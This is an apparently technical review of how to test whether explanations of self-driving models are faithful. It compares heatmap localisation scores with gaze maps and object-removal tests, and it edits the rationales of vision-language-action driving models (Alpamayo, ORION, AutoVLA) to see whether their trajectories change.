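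Researchers can also replace the labelled box with a map of where people looked. They record each viewer's fixations (the points where the eyes came to rest), blur each one into a soft spot and combine the spots from all the viewers. They then compare this gaze map with the heatmap pixel by pixel, calculating either the correlation or the typical size of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists several large driver-gaze datasets, including BDD-A, which has over 1,200 videos, and DADA-2000, which has 2,000 videos of accidents.

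However, gaze is an imperfect record of what drivers attend to. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) points out that distracted or inexperienced drivers may not look at an important object, and that others may notice it in their peripheral vision.

### Faithful heatmaps of flawed models

All of these scores assume that the model should use what people use. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* acknowledges this assumption and describes an experiment in which it fails. The researchers trained a detector on photographs in which they had added a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they later moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the heatmap correctly highlighted the dot. The pointing game counts a heatmap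 that peaks on a dot outside the hydrant's box as a miss, even though it would count one that wrongly highlights the hydrant as a hit.

In a less artificial case, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025, *PlanT 2.0*) studied a driving planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, which makes it easy to move or delete an object. They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a road partly blocked by roadworks. When they deleted the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, the planner failed to react. A faithful explanation of its usual swerve would therefore highlight the cones and not the sign.

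That explanation's score would depend on the label. It would be a miss if annotators had boxed only the sign and a hit if they had boxed the roadworks as a whole, but the hit wouldn't show that the planner ignores a sign without cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues also found that the planner still swerved when they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, a fault that neither label would reveal.

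Some causes of a planner's decisions are not objects, so no box in the scene corresponds to them. The same planner used the angle of its own car as a sign that the road was clear. With oncoming traffic in the way, it planned to wait, but when the researchers turned the car by about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The planner had learned from an expert program that only began to pull out when it was safe, so in the training data the road was always clear when the car was turned. An explanation that highlighted the oncoming traffic would look sensible but be wrong.

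*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that any method that favours foreground objects will score well, whatever the model does. A program that drew a box around every pedestrian might get an almost perfect score without running the driving model.

Improving a localisation score may leave faithfulness unchanged. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this on brain scans, not driving images, in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained one tumour classifier normally and another to produce consistent heatmaps when an image was flipped or cropped. With the second classifier, the pointing-game score rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of importance inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. On the faithfulness tests, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41,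 and a third removal test gave 0.57 for both classifiers.

Akter and colleagues' result shows that localisation can clearly improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. The differences in faithfulness are small and come from only one random seed, so they do not show that the extra training harmed faithfulness. Earlier research had found that a classifier could identify the tumour types in this data set from parts of the scan outside the tumour. Some of the highlighting that appeared misplaced may therefore have accurately shown what the model used.

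Localisation scores are more useful alongside a removal test. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) suggests using the two together to find models that have learned an effective but counterintuitive cue. If removing the highlighted region changes the decision but the region lies outside the label, the fault is probably in the model rather than the heatmap. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) also suggests that cases where the highlighted region misses the label may be the most informative, so an engineer would learn more from examining them than from the average score.

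### Training heatmaps to resemble human gaze

If people and models used the same evidence, human gaze could help make heatmaps more faithful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* with two object detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, which they had trained on street scenes but which do not plan a path.

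Forty-nine participants viewed one set of 160 driving images, and 27 viewed another set of 160. They searched each image for cars, trucks and buses, pressed the space bar when they thought they had found them all, and then clicked on where the vehicles had been. An eye tracker recorded their fixations during the search.

Liu and colleagues then treated each gaze map as a heatmap of the detector and tested it with deletion and insertion. They ran the same tests on heatmaps from four gradient methods, which estimate importance from how sensitive the detector's output is to its internal features. The gaze maps were more faithful in most comparisons, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked. However, two of the gradient methods did better on deletion with Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues discount this result because the Faster R-CNN heatmaps were fragmented, which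 can distort deletion scores. Their objection is reasonable, but without the deletion result, only insertion supports the claim that gaze maps were more faithful for this detector.

They next built a heatmap method with eight adjustable numbers, which control how much it blurs the map and how it weights positive and negative values. They tuned these numbers on the first set of images to make the heatmaps resemble the gaze maps, then tested them on the second set. The tuning did not change the detectors, whereas training a driving model on human gaze could change what the model relies on.

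On the second set, the correlation with gaze was above 0.7 for both detectors, higher than for any untuned method. Faithfulness also improved, again except on the deletion test with Faster R-CNN. The same settings also gave the best results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

In image classification, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that human gaze maps were less faithful than gradient heatmaps. They used two classifiers, 144 photographs of things such as lions, pizzas and umbrellas, and gaze data from people who had either named the object or explained how they could tell what it was. Tuning the heatmaps to resemble gaze raised their correlation with it, a measure of plausibility, but slightly lowered their faithfulness in most cases.

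Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors use similar features, which existing heatmap methods failed to capture, whereas people and classifiers use different ones. Their breakdown of the method suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gain. The table compares the untuned heatmaps, heatmaps with only the tuned blur, and the full method. Liu and colleagues measured deletion as a loss of confidence, so a higher number is better on both tests.

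| Detector | Heatmap | Correlation with gaze | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Untuned | 0.36 | 0.448 | 0.010 |
| YOLOv5s | Blur only | 0.67 | 0.561 | 0.081 |
| YOLOv5s | Full method | 0.69 | 0.566 | 0.084 |
| Faster R-CNN | Untuned | 0.54 | 0.776 | 0.056 |
| Faster R-CNN | Blur only | 0.64 | 0.669 | 0.132 |
| Faster R-CNN | Full method | 0.72 | 0.670 | 0.129 |

For YOLOv5s, blur accounts for about 95% of the improvement in faithfulness. The untuned YOLOv5s heatmaps highlighted very small areas, and those for Faster R-CNN had a grid pattern left by one of the network's internal steps. Blurring fixes both defects. The classifiers' heatmaps had neither defect, so tuning had less to fix. The human gaze data helped to choose the width of the blur, but an engineer might have found a similar width by trying several and keeping the one that gave the most faithful heatmaps.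 Liu and colleagues did not report that comparison, which would show how much the gaze data contributed.

The tasks may also explain part of the difference. A detector has to locate each vehicle, so hiding the vehicle nearly always worsens its performance, and people searching for vehicles look at them. Almost any map that highlighted the vehicles would therefore do fairly well. A classifier only has to identify what is in the picture, and can use any texture or background that indicates the answer. Gaze also depends on what people are trying to do. In the classification study, gaze maps from people who explained their answers were more faithful than those from people who only named the object, perhaps because people can name an object after glancing at one distinctive part. A driver deciding whether to brake might look at different things.

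A heatmap that looks more like human gaze on a given image is not necessarily much more faithful. Across individual images, the correlation between resemblance to gaze and insertion score was only 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. Resemblance to gaze did not correlate significantly with deletion score.

### Letting an expert see only one vehicle

Human labels and gaze maps do not show whether a highlighted object mattered for driving. In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) proposed a test that does. Their model, also called PlanT, is a transformer, a network that uses numbers called attention weights to control how much information each part of its calculation takes from each object. They added up these weights for each vehicle and used the total as its relevance.

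Their Relative Filtered Driving Score uses a rule-based expert program that drives well in the simulator because it has access to information that PlanT lacks, such as the other vehicles' actions. The test works as follows:

1. The planner processes the current scene, but its plan does not control the car.
2. The tester ranks the surrounding vehicles by their relevance to the planner.
3. The expert drives the car, but it can see only the top-ranked vehicle when it checks for collisions.
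4. The planner ranks the vehicles again as the scene changes, and the expert continues to the end of the route.
5. The tester divides the expert's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions, by its score when it can see every vehicle.

A score of 100 means the expert drove as well with one visible vehicle as with all of them. The expert scored 29.13 when shown only the nearest vehicle and 96.82 when shown only the vehicle ranked highest by PlanT's attention. Renz and colleagues also tested PlanCNN, a planner that takes an image of the scene from above. They ranked vehicles for PlanCNN by deleting each one and measuring how far the planned path moved. The expert scored 82.83 when shown only the top vehicle in this ranking.

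These results are good evidence that PlanT's attention usually picks out a vehicle that a good driver needs to know about, but not that PlanT acts on it, because the score doesn't depend on the planner's own driving. Renz and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it allows a fair comparison between planners that drive well and those that drive badly. But a planner could give most attention to the right vehicle, choose its speed for some other reason, and still score 100.

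The score can also penalise a faithful ranking. Suppose a planner brakes because of a parked van and would ignore a car cutting in ahead. An accurate explanation ranks the van first, but the expert, given only the van, hits the car and the score falls. An explanation that wrongly ranked the car first would score higher. This also makes the gap between PlanT and PlanCNN hard to interpret. PlanCNN's ranking came from deleting objects, which directly measures their effect on the plan, so its lower score may mean that PlanCNN often reacted to the wrong vehicle and that the ranking correctly reflected this.

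PlanT had another advantage over the nearest-vehicle rule because it had learned to drive by imitating the same expert. That expert brakes for one vehicle at a time, so a planner that learned to find this vehicle would do well on the test. In many scenes, people think more than one vehicle matters.

Gupta and colleagues showed 409 short simulator videos, filmed from above, to 188 people with US driving licences. The participants marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over the driving when the video ended. At least five people labelled each video, and an object counted as important if at least three of them marked it. About 46% of the videos had two or more important objects, and about 9% had none.

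PlanT's attention matched these labels less well than the nearest-object rule did, although it had beaten that rule in Renz and colleagues' test. Its average precision, which is high when a ranking puts the important objects first, was 0.572, against 0.630 for distance alone. Ranking objects by how far another driving model's path moved when each was deleted scored 0.466. Gupta and colleagues reached 0.710 by also simulating what would happen if vehicles suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lane.

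The order changed because the participants had marked anything that might become dangerous, including vehicles that had no effect on the current plan. That standard is sensible for a system that warns human drivers but poor for judging faithfulness. In one scene, deleting a truck made the driving model plan to slow down, and Gupta and colleagues counted the truck's high importance as an error. The importance score was a poor guide to what a driver should watch, but it correctly reflected an odd reaction in the model. They recognise that such errors can help developers find situations where a driving model behaves unexpectedly.

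### Attention compared with removing objects

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested attention against the planner's own behaviour. They used PlanT 2.0 and more than 80,000 simulated scenes. In each scene they deleted one object at a time and measured how much the planned speed and path changed. They defined an object's relevance as

*R* = max(change in speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift in path / 1.5 m),

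and counted the object as relevant if *R* was above 1. For example, if deleting a car raised the planned speed by 3 m/s and moved the path by 0.3 m, *R* would be the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the car would be relevant. The two divisors are noise levels. PlanT 2.0 changes its plan slightly when the same objects appear in a different order, and 99% of those changes were smaller than 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m.

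Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then ranked the objects by attention and looked for a sharp drop. They divided each object's attention score by the next one down, stopped at the first ratio above a threshold, and classified that object and all those above it as relevant. They tried three ways of combining the weights from different parts of the network. The table shows the results for summing all the weights, as in the original PlanT study. Recall is the share of truly relevant objects that were classified as relevant, and precision is the share of objects classified as relevant that truly were.

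| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The recall and precision figures come from different thresholds, 1.1 and 2.0, each the best for that measure, so attention could not achieve both at once. Even at the most selective setting, about half of the objects that attention highlighted at intersections, and almost three-quarters of those on straight roads, had no effect above the noise level. Of the other two methods, using only the last layer's weights had the lowest recall and precision, while tracing attention through successive layers was more precise but missed more relevant objects.

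PlanT 2.0's attention was mostly on the vehicle directly ahead. This works on a single-lane road, where that vehicle is usually the only one that can matter. At one intersection, however, the attention was on a vehicle ahead that was already leaving, and it missed a vehicle crossing the car's path that was affecting the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this pattern comes from training, since PlanT 2.0 imitates an expert that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. This might also help explain the original PlanT's high score, because explanations score well on that test if they reliably identify the vehicle the expert would respond to.

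The low recall with two relevant objects may be partly due to the threshold rather than to attention. A rule that usually picks one object cannot have recall much above 50% when two are relevant. Suppose three objects have attention scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The first score is 1.25 times the second, so a rule with a threshold of 1.1 stops there and picks only one object, although the large drop comes after the second.

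The removal test can also miss causes. It deletes one object at a time, so it misses a cause when another object would be enough to stop the car. Noise levels of 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m are also high enough to hide modest effects. Both problems would make attention look less precise than it is, but they would not explain why attention missed the crossing vehicle, whose removal changed the plan.

### Equally good models with different explanations

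Even a perfect record of what one model used might not describe another model that performs just as well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured it on 2,131 real driving scenes in which people had labelled the objects relevant to the driver's decision. The models predicted or accounted for the car's action, such as steering left slowly, from descriptions of how objects were placed and moving relative to one another, but did not drive the car themselves. The researchers then identified the object that each model treated as the action's cause.

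Spieker and colleagues trained 100 models built from decision trees, which all performed within about 2% of one another. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together, and kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best. For each model and scene, they ranked about 40 features, such as an object's distance or direction of movement, by importance. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

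The average *W* was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the neural networks. Random rankings from 32 models would average about 0.03, so the networks barely agreed. The tree models agreed much better on the few most important features and mostly disagreed about lower-ranked ones.

Agreement was higher among models that had picked the object people had labelled, but it was still only 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. These models were therefore often relying on different facts about the same object. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because if a pedestrian's distance and position carry much the same information, two models can give them different weights and still behave alike. The study compared only features, so it does not show how often equally good models would choose different objects.

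It does weaken the case for a single human-labelled answer. Spieker and colleagues note that a person on a crosswalk and a ball rolling into the road could each be a good reason to stop, and that they could not tell from their data whether models that disagreed had found equally valid reasons or spurious ones. The same problem arises with the three models in the earlier example of the pedestrian and the brake lights. If the label is "pedestrian", a heatmap that highlights her is scored as fully correct for every model, including the one that reacts only to the lights.

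Spieker and colleagues suggest leaving out objects already identified as relevant and seeing how the models respond. In a driving test, this would be a way to check the label, since removing a pedestrian should change the plan if she was its cause.

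## Changing the stated reasons to see whether the trajectory changes

Testers can erase a pedestrian from the image to see whether the pedestrian affected the plan. They can also edit the rationale that a vision-language-action model (VLA) writes before it plans. For example, if the model has written that it will slow down for a pedestrian, a tester can replace that sentence with one saying that the road is clear. If the rationale affects the plan, the model should now plan to drive faster. If the trajectory stays the same, the original sentence probably had little effect on the braking, at least in that scene.

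### How the trajectory can bypass the text

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model of the same name. A vision-language model converts the camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the small units that language models process, and then writes a short passage of reasoning. As it does so, it stores intermediate results for every token. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature (how sharply the car turns), one for each tenth of a second. Together, the pairs define a 6.4-second trajectory.

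The action expert reads the stored results for the images, the recent motion and the text, so it does not need the text to detect someone on the crossing. It may still have learned to use the text during training, because labellers could see the next six seconds of video when they recorded the driver's decision. The training text could therefore reveal whether the driver was about to turn or go straight when the images alone did not make this clear.

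Other VLAs connect the text to the trajectory differently. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and the action to take. Its language model then processes the images and the answers together and passes a compact numerical summary to a planner. AutoVLA's language model produces the trajectory itself, without a separate planner. It writes its reasoning and then continues with tokens that stand for short movements of the car, but it can still draw on the images when choosing those tokens.

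Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* that neither a separate planner nor movement tokens guarantee that the rationale controls the trajectory. To address this, they trained a VLA on text that records how rule-based planners chose each trajectory, so that the text and the trajectory in the training data come from the same calculation. This nearly halved the model's average error over three seconds. But the trained network can still plan from the images alone, so the lower error does not show that it follows its text.

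Developers can also reward a model when its planned movements match the behaviour described in its text. NVIDIA did this during a later stage of training, using a set of rules to check for a match. The consistency score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 when this reward was combined with one for good reasoning, but fell to 0.53 with the reasoning reward alone. However, a model can earn the consistency reward either by planning what it wrote or by writing what it was going to plan anyway. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) therefore treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

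### Replacing the rationale and measuring the effect

To find out whether the text makes a difference, a tester has to intervene. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, and Manalu and colleagues both did so in roughly the same way:

1. The model processes a scene, writes its rationale and plans a trajectory.
2. The tester replaces the rationale and makes the model plan again from the new text. The images, the car's recent motion, any instructions and the random numbers stay the same.
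3. The tester measures how far the trajectory has moved.

Both teams also reinserted each model's own rationale unchanged, to check that the procedure itself did not move the trajectory. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the difference was zero for the Alpamayo models and under 2 mm for ORION.

Manalu and colleagues added two reference points. Because a network may react to any change of wording, they measured how far the trajectory moved after a harmless paraphrase and subtracted this from the effect of each edit. They also blanked the cameras to see how strongly each model responded to losing its view of the road. If *D* is the distance between two trajectories, then

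effect of an edit = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

relative effect = average effect of the edit / average *D*(cameras blanked, original).

For *D* they mainly used average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points on the two trajectories. If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 m on average, a paraphrase by 0.3 m and blanking the cameras by 3 m, the edit's effect is 0.6 m and its relative effect is 20%.

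This measure ignores the direction of the change, so a model that sped up when the new text called for a stop could score the same as one that braked. The response to blanking the cameras is also not a natural maximum. A model that mostly continues at its recent speed might respond little when the cameras go blank, and dividing by that small response would make the influence of its text look large.

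### Agreement without dependence in ORION

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5 in the CARLA simulator. Before editing anything, they measured how often the rationale agreed with the planned action. Three language models labeled each rationale as speeding up, holding speed or slowing down, and a set of rules labeled the planned change in speed the same way. An ambiguous case could have two labels, and any overlap counted as agreement.

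ORION's text agreed with its actions 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and distance. Agreement for Alpamayo-1.5 fell to 13% at 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane, and to 47% within 10 m of a crossing pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the Alpamayo models slowed early and were already moving slowly while their text still said to slow down.

The measure may also be partly responsible. Between 2 and 4 m/s, it classified Alpamayo-1.5 as holding its speed on 2,124 of 2,125 one-metre stretches of road, although a car has to pass through those speeds whenever it stops or starts. The rules count a change of less than 10% as holding speed. If the controller sets its target only a tenth of a second ahead, a 10% change at 3 m/s would require firm braking of 3 m/s², and gentler braking would be classified as holding speed.

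Replacing ORION's text cast doubt on earlier signs that it was the more faithful model. Nguyen and colleagues wrote rationales that called for a stop because of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, and inserted them when the road was empty. ORION then planned to travel about 0.2 m further over the next three seconds. When it followed these plans in the simulator, its average speed rose from 6.5 to about 8.2 m/s.

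They then took a rationale that ORION had written itself just before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive. This did slow the car, cutting the planned distance by an average of 0.437 m, even though the text advised the car to maintain its speed. Shuffling the words at random cut the distance by almost as much, 0.429 m. They had noticed that the word "depicts" was influential, so they also replaced the entire rationale with that word, repeated to the same length. The planned distance fell by 0.846 m, almost twice as much as with the real text.

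Shuffling the words would not be enough to show that the trajectory is insensitive to their meaning, because a network might still respond to individual words such as "stationary". The results with a repeated word are stronger evidence, as is the fact that ORION sped up in response to warnings. The planned distance also depended on the amount of text. Three repetitions of "depicts" in each answer lengthened it by 0.23 m, while 150 repetitions shortened it by 3.7 m.

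ORION's text and trajectory probably show high agreement because both respond to the same images. When a car stops ahead, the model writes about it and also brakes, but the braking does not depend on what the text means. A test that only compares the two outputs cannot detect whether the text affects the trajectory.

### Text that changes speed in Alpamayo-1.5

Alpamayo-1.5 had lower agreement but responded to the meaning of its text. The table shows how much its planned distance over two seconds changed on average when Nguyen and colleagues replaced its rationale on two empty routes.

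| Inserted rationale | City route | Suburban route |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text, unchanged | 0 m | 0 m |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m | +0.23 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | −0.35 m | −0.33 m |
| Stop for a stationary car in the lane | −0.39 m | −0.33 m |

These changes to a single plan are small, but a driving model replans many times a second, so they can add up. When the car followed its altered plans on the city route, the sentence about a stationary car held it back by 20.1 m within 5.9 seconds. The sentence telling it to accelerate made no clear difference on that route.

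The model's own text could have a similar effect. On the suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5 tended to get stuck while its text described nonexistent speed bumps and animals, and it did not finish in any of the four trials. With the text about accelerating instead, it finished every time.

The opposite effects of "accelerate" and "stop" are good evidence that the text's meaning affects the trajectory, but not that the stated reason does. Both braking sentences include an instruction to stop and a reason for it, and they had similar effects, so the model may have responded only to the word "stop". To test the reason, a researcher would have to keep the instruction and change only the cause, for example by replacing the pedestrian with a distant bird. If the trajectory stayed the same, the text would be affecting it through the stated decision, and the words after "because" might be irrelevant.

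### Edits on recorded drives

Manalu and colleagues tested the same three models and AutoVLA on recordings of real driving. They used 799 scenes from a data set called DriveLM and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. They made five kinds of edit:

- Deletion removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with meaningless symbols of the same length.
- A swap inserts a decision from another scene.
- A mistake uses a language model to rewrite the decision, for example by changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right.
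- Negation uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example by turning a stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the path is clear.

The next table gives each edit's relative effect, calculated from their average displacements.

| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
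| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

ORION again responded more to the presence and form of the text than to its meaning. Two teams have now found this independently, one in a simulator and the other on recorded drives. AutoVLA showed a similar pattern on both data sets, although rewriting its decision still had an effect of 8% to 10%. Alpamayo-R1 responded to mistakes but hardly at all to swaps or negations, which is hard to explain if it consistently used the decision in its text.

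Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. The largest effect was 19% of the response to blanked cameras and displaced the trajectory by 0.64 m on average and 2.1 m at the end. Manalu and colleagues regard this as weak coupling, but a difference of two metres can determine whether a car stops before a crosswalk.

Deleting the rationale moved Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory no more than rewording it did, whereas a contradictory rationale moved it considerably. The text can evidently change the plan, but it is seldom necessary, in the sense used earlier for heatmaps. When the text agrees with the images, as a good rationale should, it may add almost nothing to what the action expert already has. Experiments that insert false text can therefore exaggerate how much an ordinary, accurate rationale contributes.

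Alpamayo-1.5 also responded more than Alpamayo-R1 in the simulator, where the sentence about a stationary car cut Alpamayo-R1's planned distance by only 0.07 m. Both teams point to the later stage of training, which rewards good behaviour, as an explanation. Manalu and colleagues describe this stage as the only difference between the two released models, since the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training. But Nguyen and colleagues say Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. If so, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rewards.

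### Left and right

Manalu and colleagues also checked agreement between the text and the trajectory without editing anything. They selected scenes in which a model's text specified a move to the left or right, then checked which side of its starting line the trajectory ended on.

| Model and data | Ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
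| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

In 66 of 74 scenes from PhysicalAI-AV, AutoVLA's trajectory also ended on the side stated in its text. Like ORION's, its trajectories usually match the text but respond little to most changes in the text's meaning. One possible reason is that AutoVLA receives a driving instruction in its input. An instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a trajectory that turns left, even if the sentence had no effect on the trajectory.

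The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the direction stated in the text is almost useless for predicting where the car will go. That would be a serious fault in an explanation, but the trajectory's endpoint is a poor measure of some manoeuvres.

The examples shown for Alpamayo-1.5 are nudges, in which the car moves slightly to one side to give an obstacle more room. NVIDIA defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset, and a car that crosses the lane line to pass an obstacle is supposed to return to its original lane. A nudge completed within 6.4 seconds may therefore be undetectable from the trajectory's endpoint.

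Bends are a bigger problem. The model gives its trajectory relative to the direction in which the car is pointing at the start, not relative to the lane. On a road of radius *R*, a car that covers a distance *L* while staying in the centre of its lane ends up to one side by about

sideways shift = *L*² / (2*R*).

At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m, it ends about 4.1 m to the right of its starting line. If it also nudges half a metre to the left and holds that offset, it still ends 3.6 m to the right, and the endpoint test records a contradiction. At this speed, any right-hand bend with a radius under about 4 km would shift the endpoint further than the nudge does. So would an initial heading half a degree to the right on a straight road, which shifts the endpoint by almost 0.6 m over 64 m.

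If bends to the left and right are equally common and unrelated to the nudges, a model could score close to 50% whether its steering always matched its text or had nothing to do with it. Alpamayo-1.5's score of 46% therefore does not show that its steering usually contradicts its text. AutoVLA's endpoints were 7 m apart, which suggests that many of its scenes involved real turns, where the endpoint is a reasonable guide. The difference between the two models' scores may therefore reflect different manoeuvres as much as different degrees of agreement between text and steering. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that human annotators found the trajectory consistent with the text for 74 of 100 reliable Alpamayo-1.5 rationales, though these came from other scenes and also covered changes of speed.

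A paired edit would avoid the problem without a map. The tester would run the same scene twice, changing only "left" to "right" in the rationale, and measure the largest sideways gap between the two trajectories. The bend affects both trajectories about equally, so most of its effect cancels out. A half-metre nudge in each direction would produce a gap of about one metre.

### Removing the object named in the rationale

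A model can follow its rationale even when the rationale is wrong about the scene, so in another test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the rationale and had the model write a new rationale and plan a new trajectory.

Software located the object and traced its outline through every frame and camera view, and people corrected the outlines. An image-editing model called ObjectClear then replaced the object with background and removed its shadows and reflections. Five annotators had compared ObjectClear with two alternatives and rated its results 4.6 out of 5 on average. The researchers discarded any scene that still contained a clue to the erased object, such as the red glow of a vehicle's tail lights. The final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The edited scenes look far more like ordinary streets than the scenes with blacked-out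 patches used in many heatmap tests.

The new rationales never described the erased object as still present or relevant, which is encouraging evidence that they were grounded in the scene and were not just stock phrases about trucks and pedestrians. But the trajectory did not always match the new rationale. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original rationale was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the rationale changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The road was the same both times, so a bend cannot explain the mismatch. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and do not report how common they are.

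When the trajectory changes, this test cannot show whether the rationale contributed, because the images and the rationale both changed. A tester could separate their effects by pairing each version of the scene with each version of the rationale. Suppose a model plans to travel the following distances over the next six seconds.

| | Rationale from the original scene | Rationale from the edited scene |
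|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian visible | 10 m | 13 m |
| Pedestrian erased | 34 m | 40 m |

Erasing the pedestrian and letting the model rewrite its text adds 30 m. Changing only the images adds 24 m, and changing only the text adds 3 m. The remaining 3 m appears only when both change. In this example, the sentence "slowing for a pedestrian" would correctly name the cause of the braking, even though most of the pedestrian's effect would not come through the sentence. Neither team ran this combined test.

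### Two verdicts on Alpamayo-1.5

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo-1.5's text strong, and Manalu and colleagues call it weak. Much of the disagreement comes from the scales they use. Nguyen and colleagues report Cohen's *d*, which divides an average effect by the spread of the data. For the braking sentences, *d* was about −1, which counts as large. It was large because the shift was consistent from step to step, although the shift was under 0.4 m. At the simulator's top speed of 8.5 m/s, a car covers 17 m in the same two seconds. If Nguyen and colleagues had compared the shift with the effect of blanking the cameras, it might have looked weak to them too.

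NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real footage, so CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to them. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to make the models rely less on vision and more on the text, and they describe their effect sizes as upper bounds. If constant extra braking caused the 0.39 m shift after two seconds in CARLA, the shift would grow to about 4 m after 6.4 seconds. The largest effect on real footage at that point was 2.1 m. This is consistent with their expectation, but the comparison is crude because the edits differed and only the real-footage figure subtracts the effect of a paraphrase.

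The two studies also looked at different kinds of movement. Nguyen and colleagues inserted only sentences about speed into the Alpamayo models. The edits by Manalu and colleagues changed speed, direction or both, and their displacement measure combines the results. Their most negative finding concerns sideways movement and rests on the endpoint test. The text may influence how fast Alpamayo-1.5 drives but have little influence on its steering. No published study has yet tested this properly.

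The meaning of the text probably has a moderate influence on Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory, and the evidence is much stronger for speed than for steering. A passenger who reads the text should not assume that it determined what the car did.

### When vision outweighs the text

*CausalDriveBench* reports a third result, which conflicts with the other two. In a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light, the researchers inserted five rationales that called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did not visibly change, even when they hid the images and the car's recent motion, which left the text as the main source of information.

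This result comes from a single scene, so it cannot outweigh two larger studies in which text did affect the same model's trajectory. The result may be specific to that scene, or the inserted text may not have reached the action expert. Reinserting the model's own rationale would not reveal that failure, because the trajectory would stay the same whether or not the text got through. A tester who finds no effect should therefore show that the same procedure can produce one, for example in a scene where text is known to affect the trajectory.

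The results for another VLA, OpenREAD, are easier to interpret. The five rationales had no effect when the model had the images. When the researchers hid the images, the trajectories began to separate, and when they also hid the recent motion, the trajectories spread out roughly as the rationales required. OpenREAD could evidently use the rationales, but the images had outweighed them.

Suppose, for example, that a model brakes when its total evidence for braking exceeds 1. A stopped car in the lane contributes 1.8, and a pedestrian near the kerb contributes 0.9. The model's own text, which calls for a stop, adds 0.5, and a false text saying the road is clear subtracts 0.5. With its own text, the model brakes for both the car (2.3) and the pedestrian (1.4). With the false text, it still brakes for the car (1.3) but not for the pedestrian (0.4). The text has the same weight in both scenes,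 but a tester who used only the stopped car would see no change in braking.

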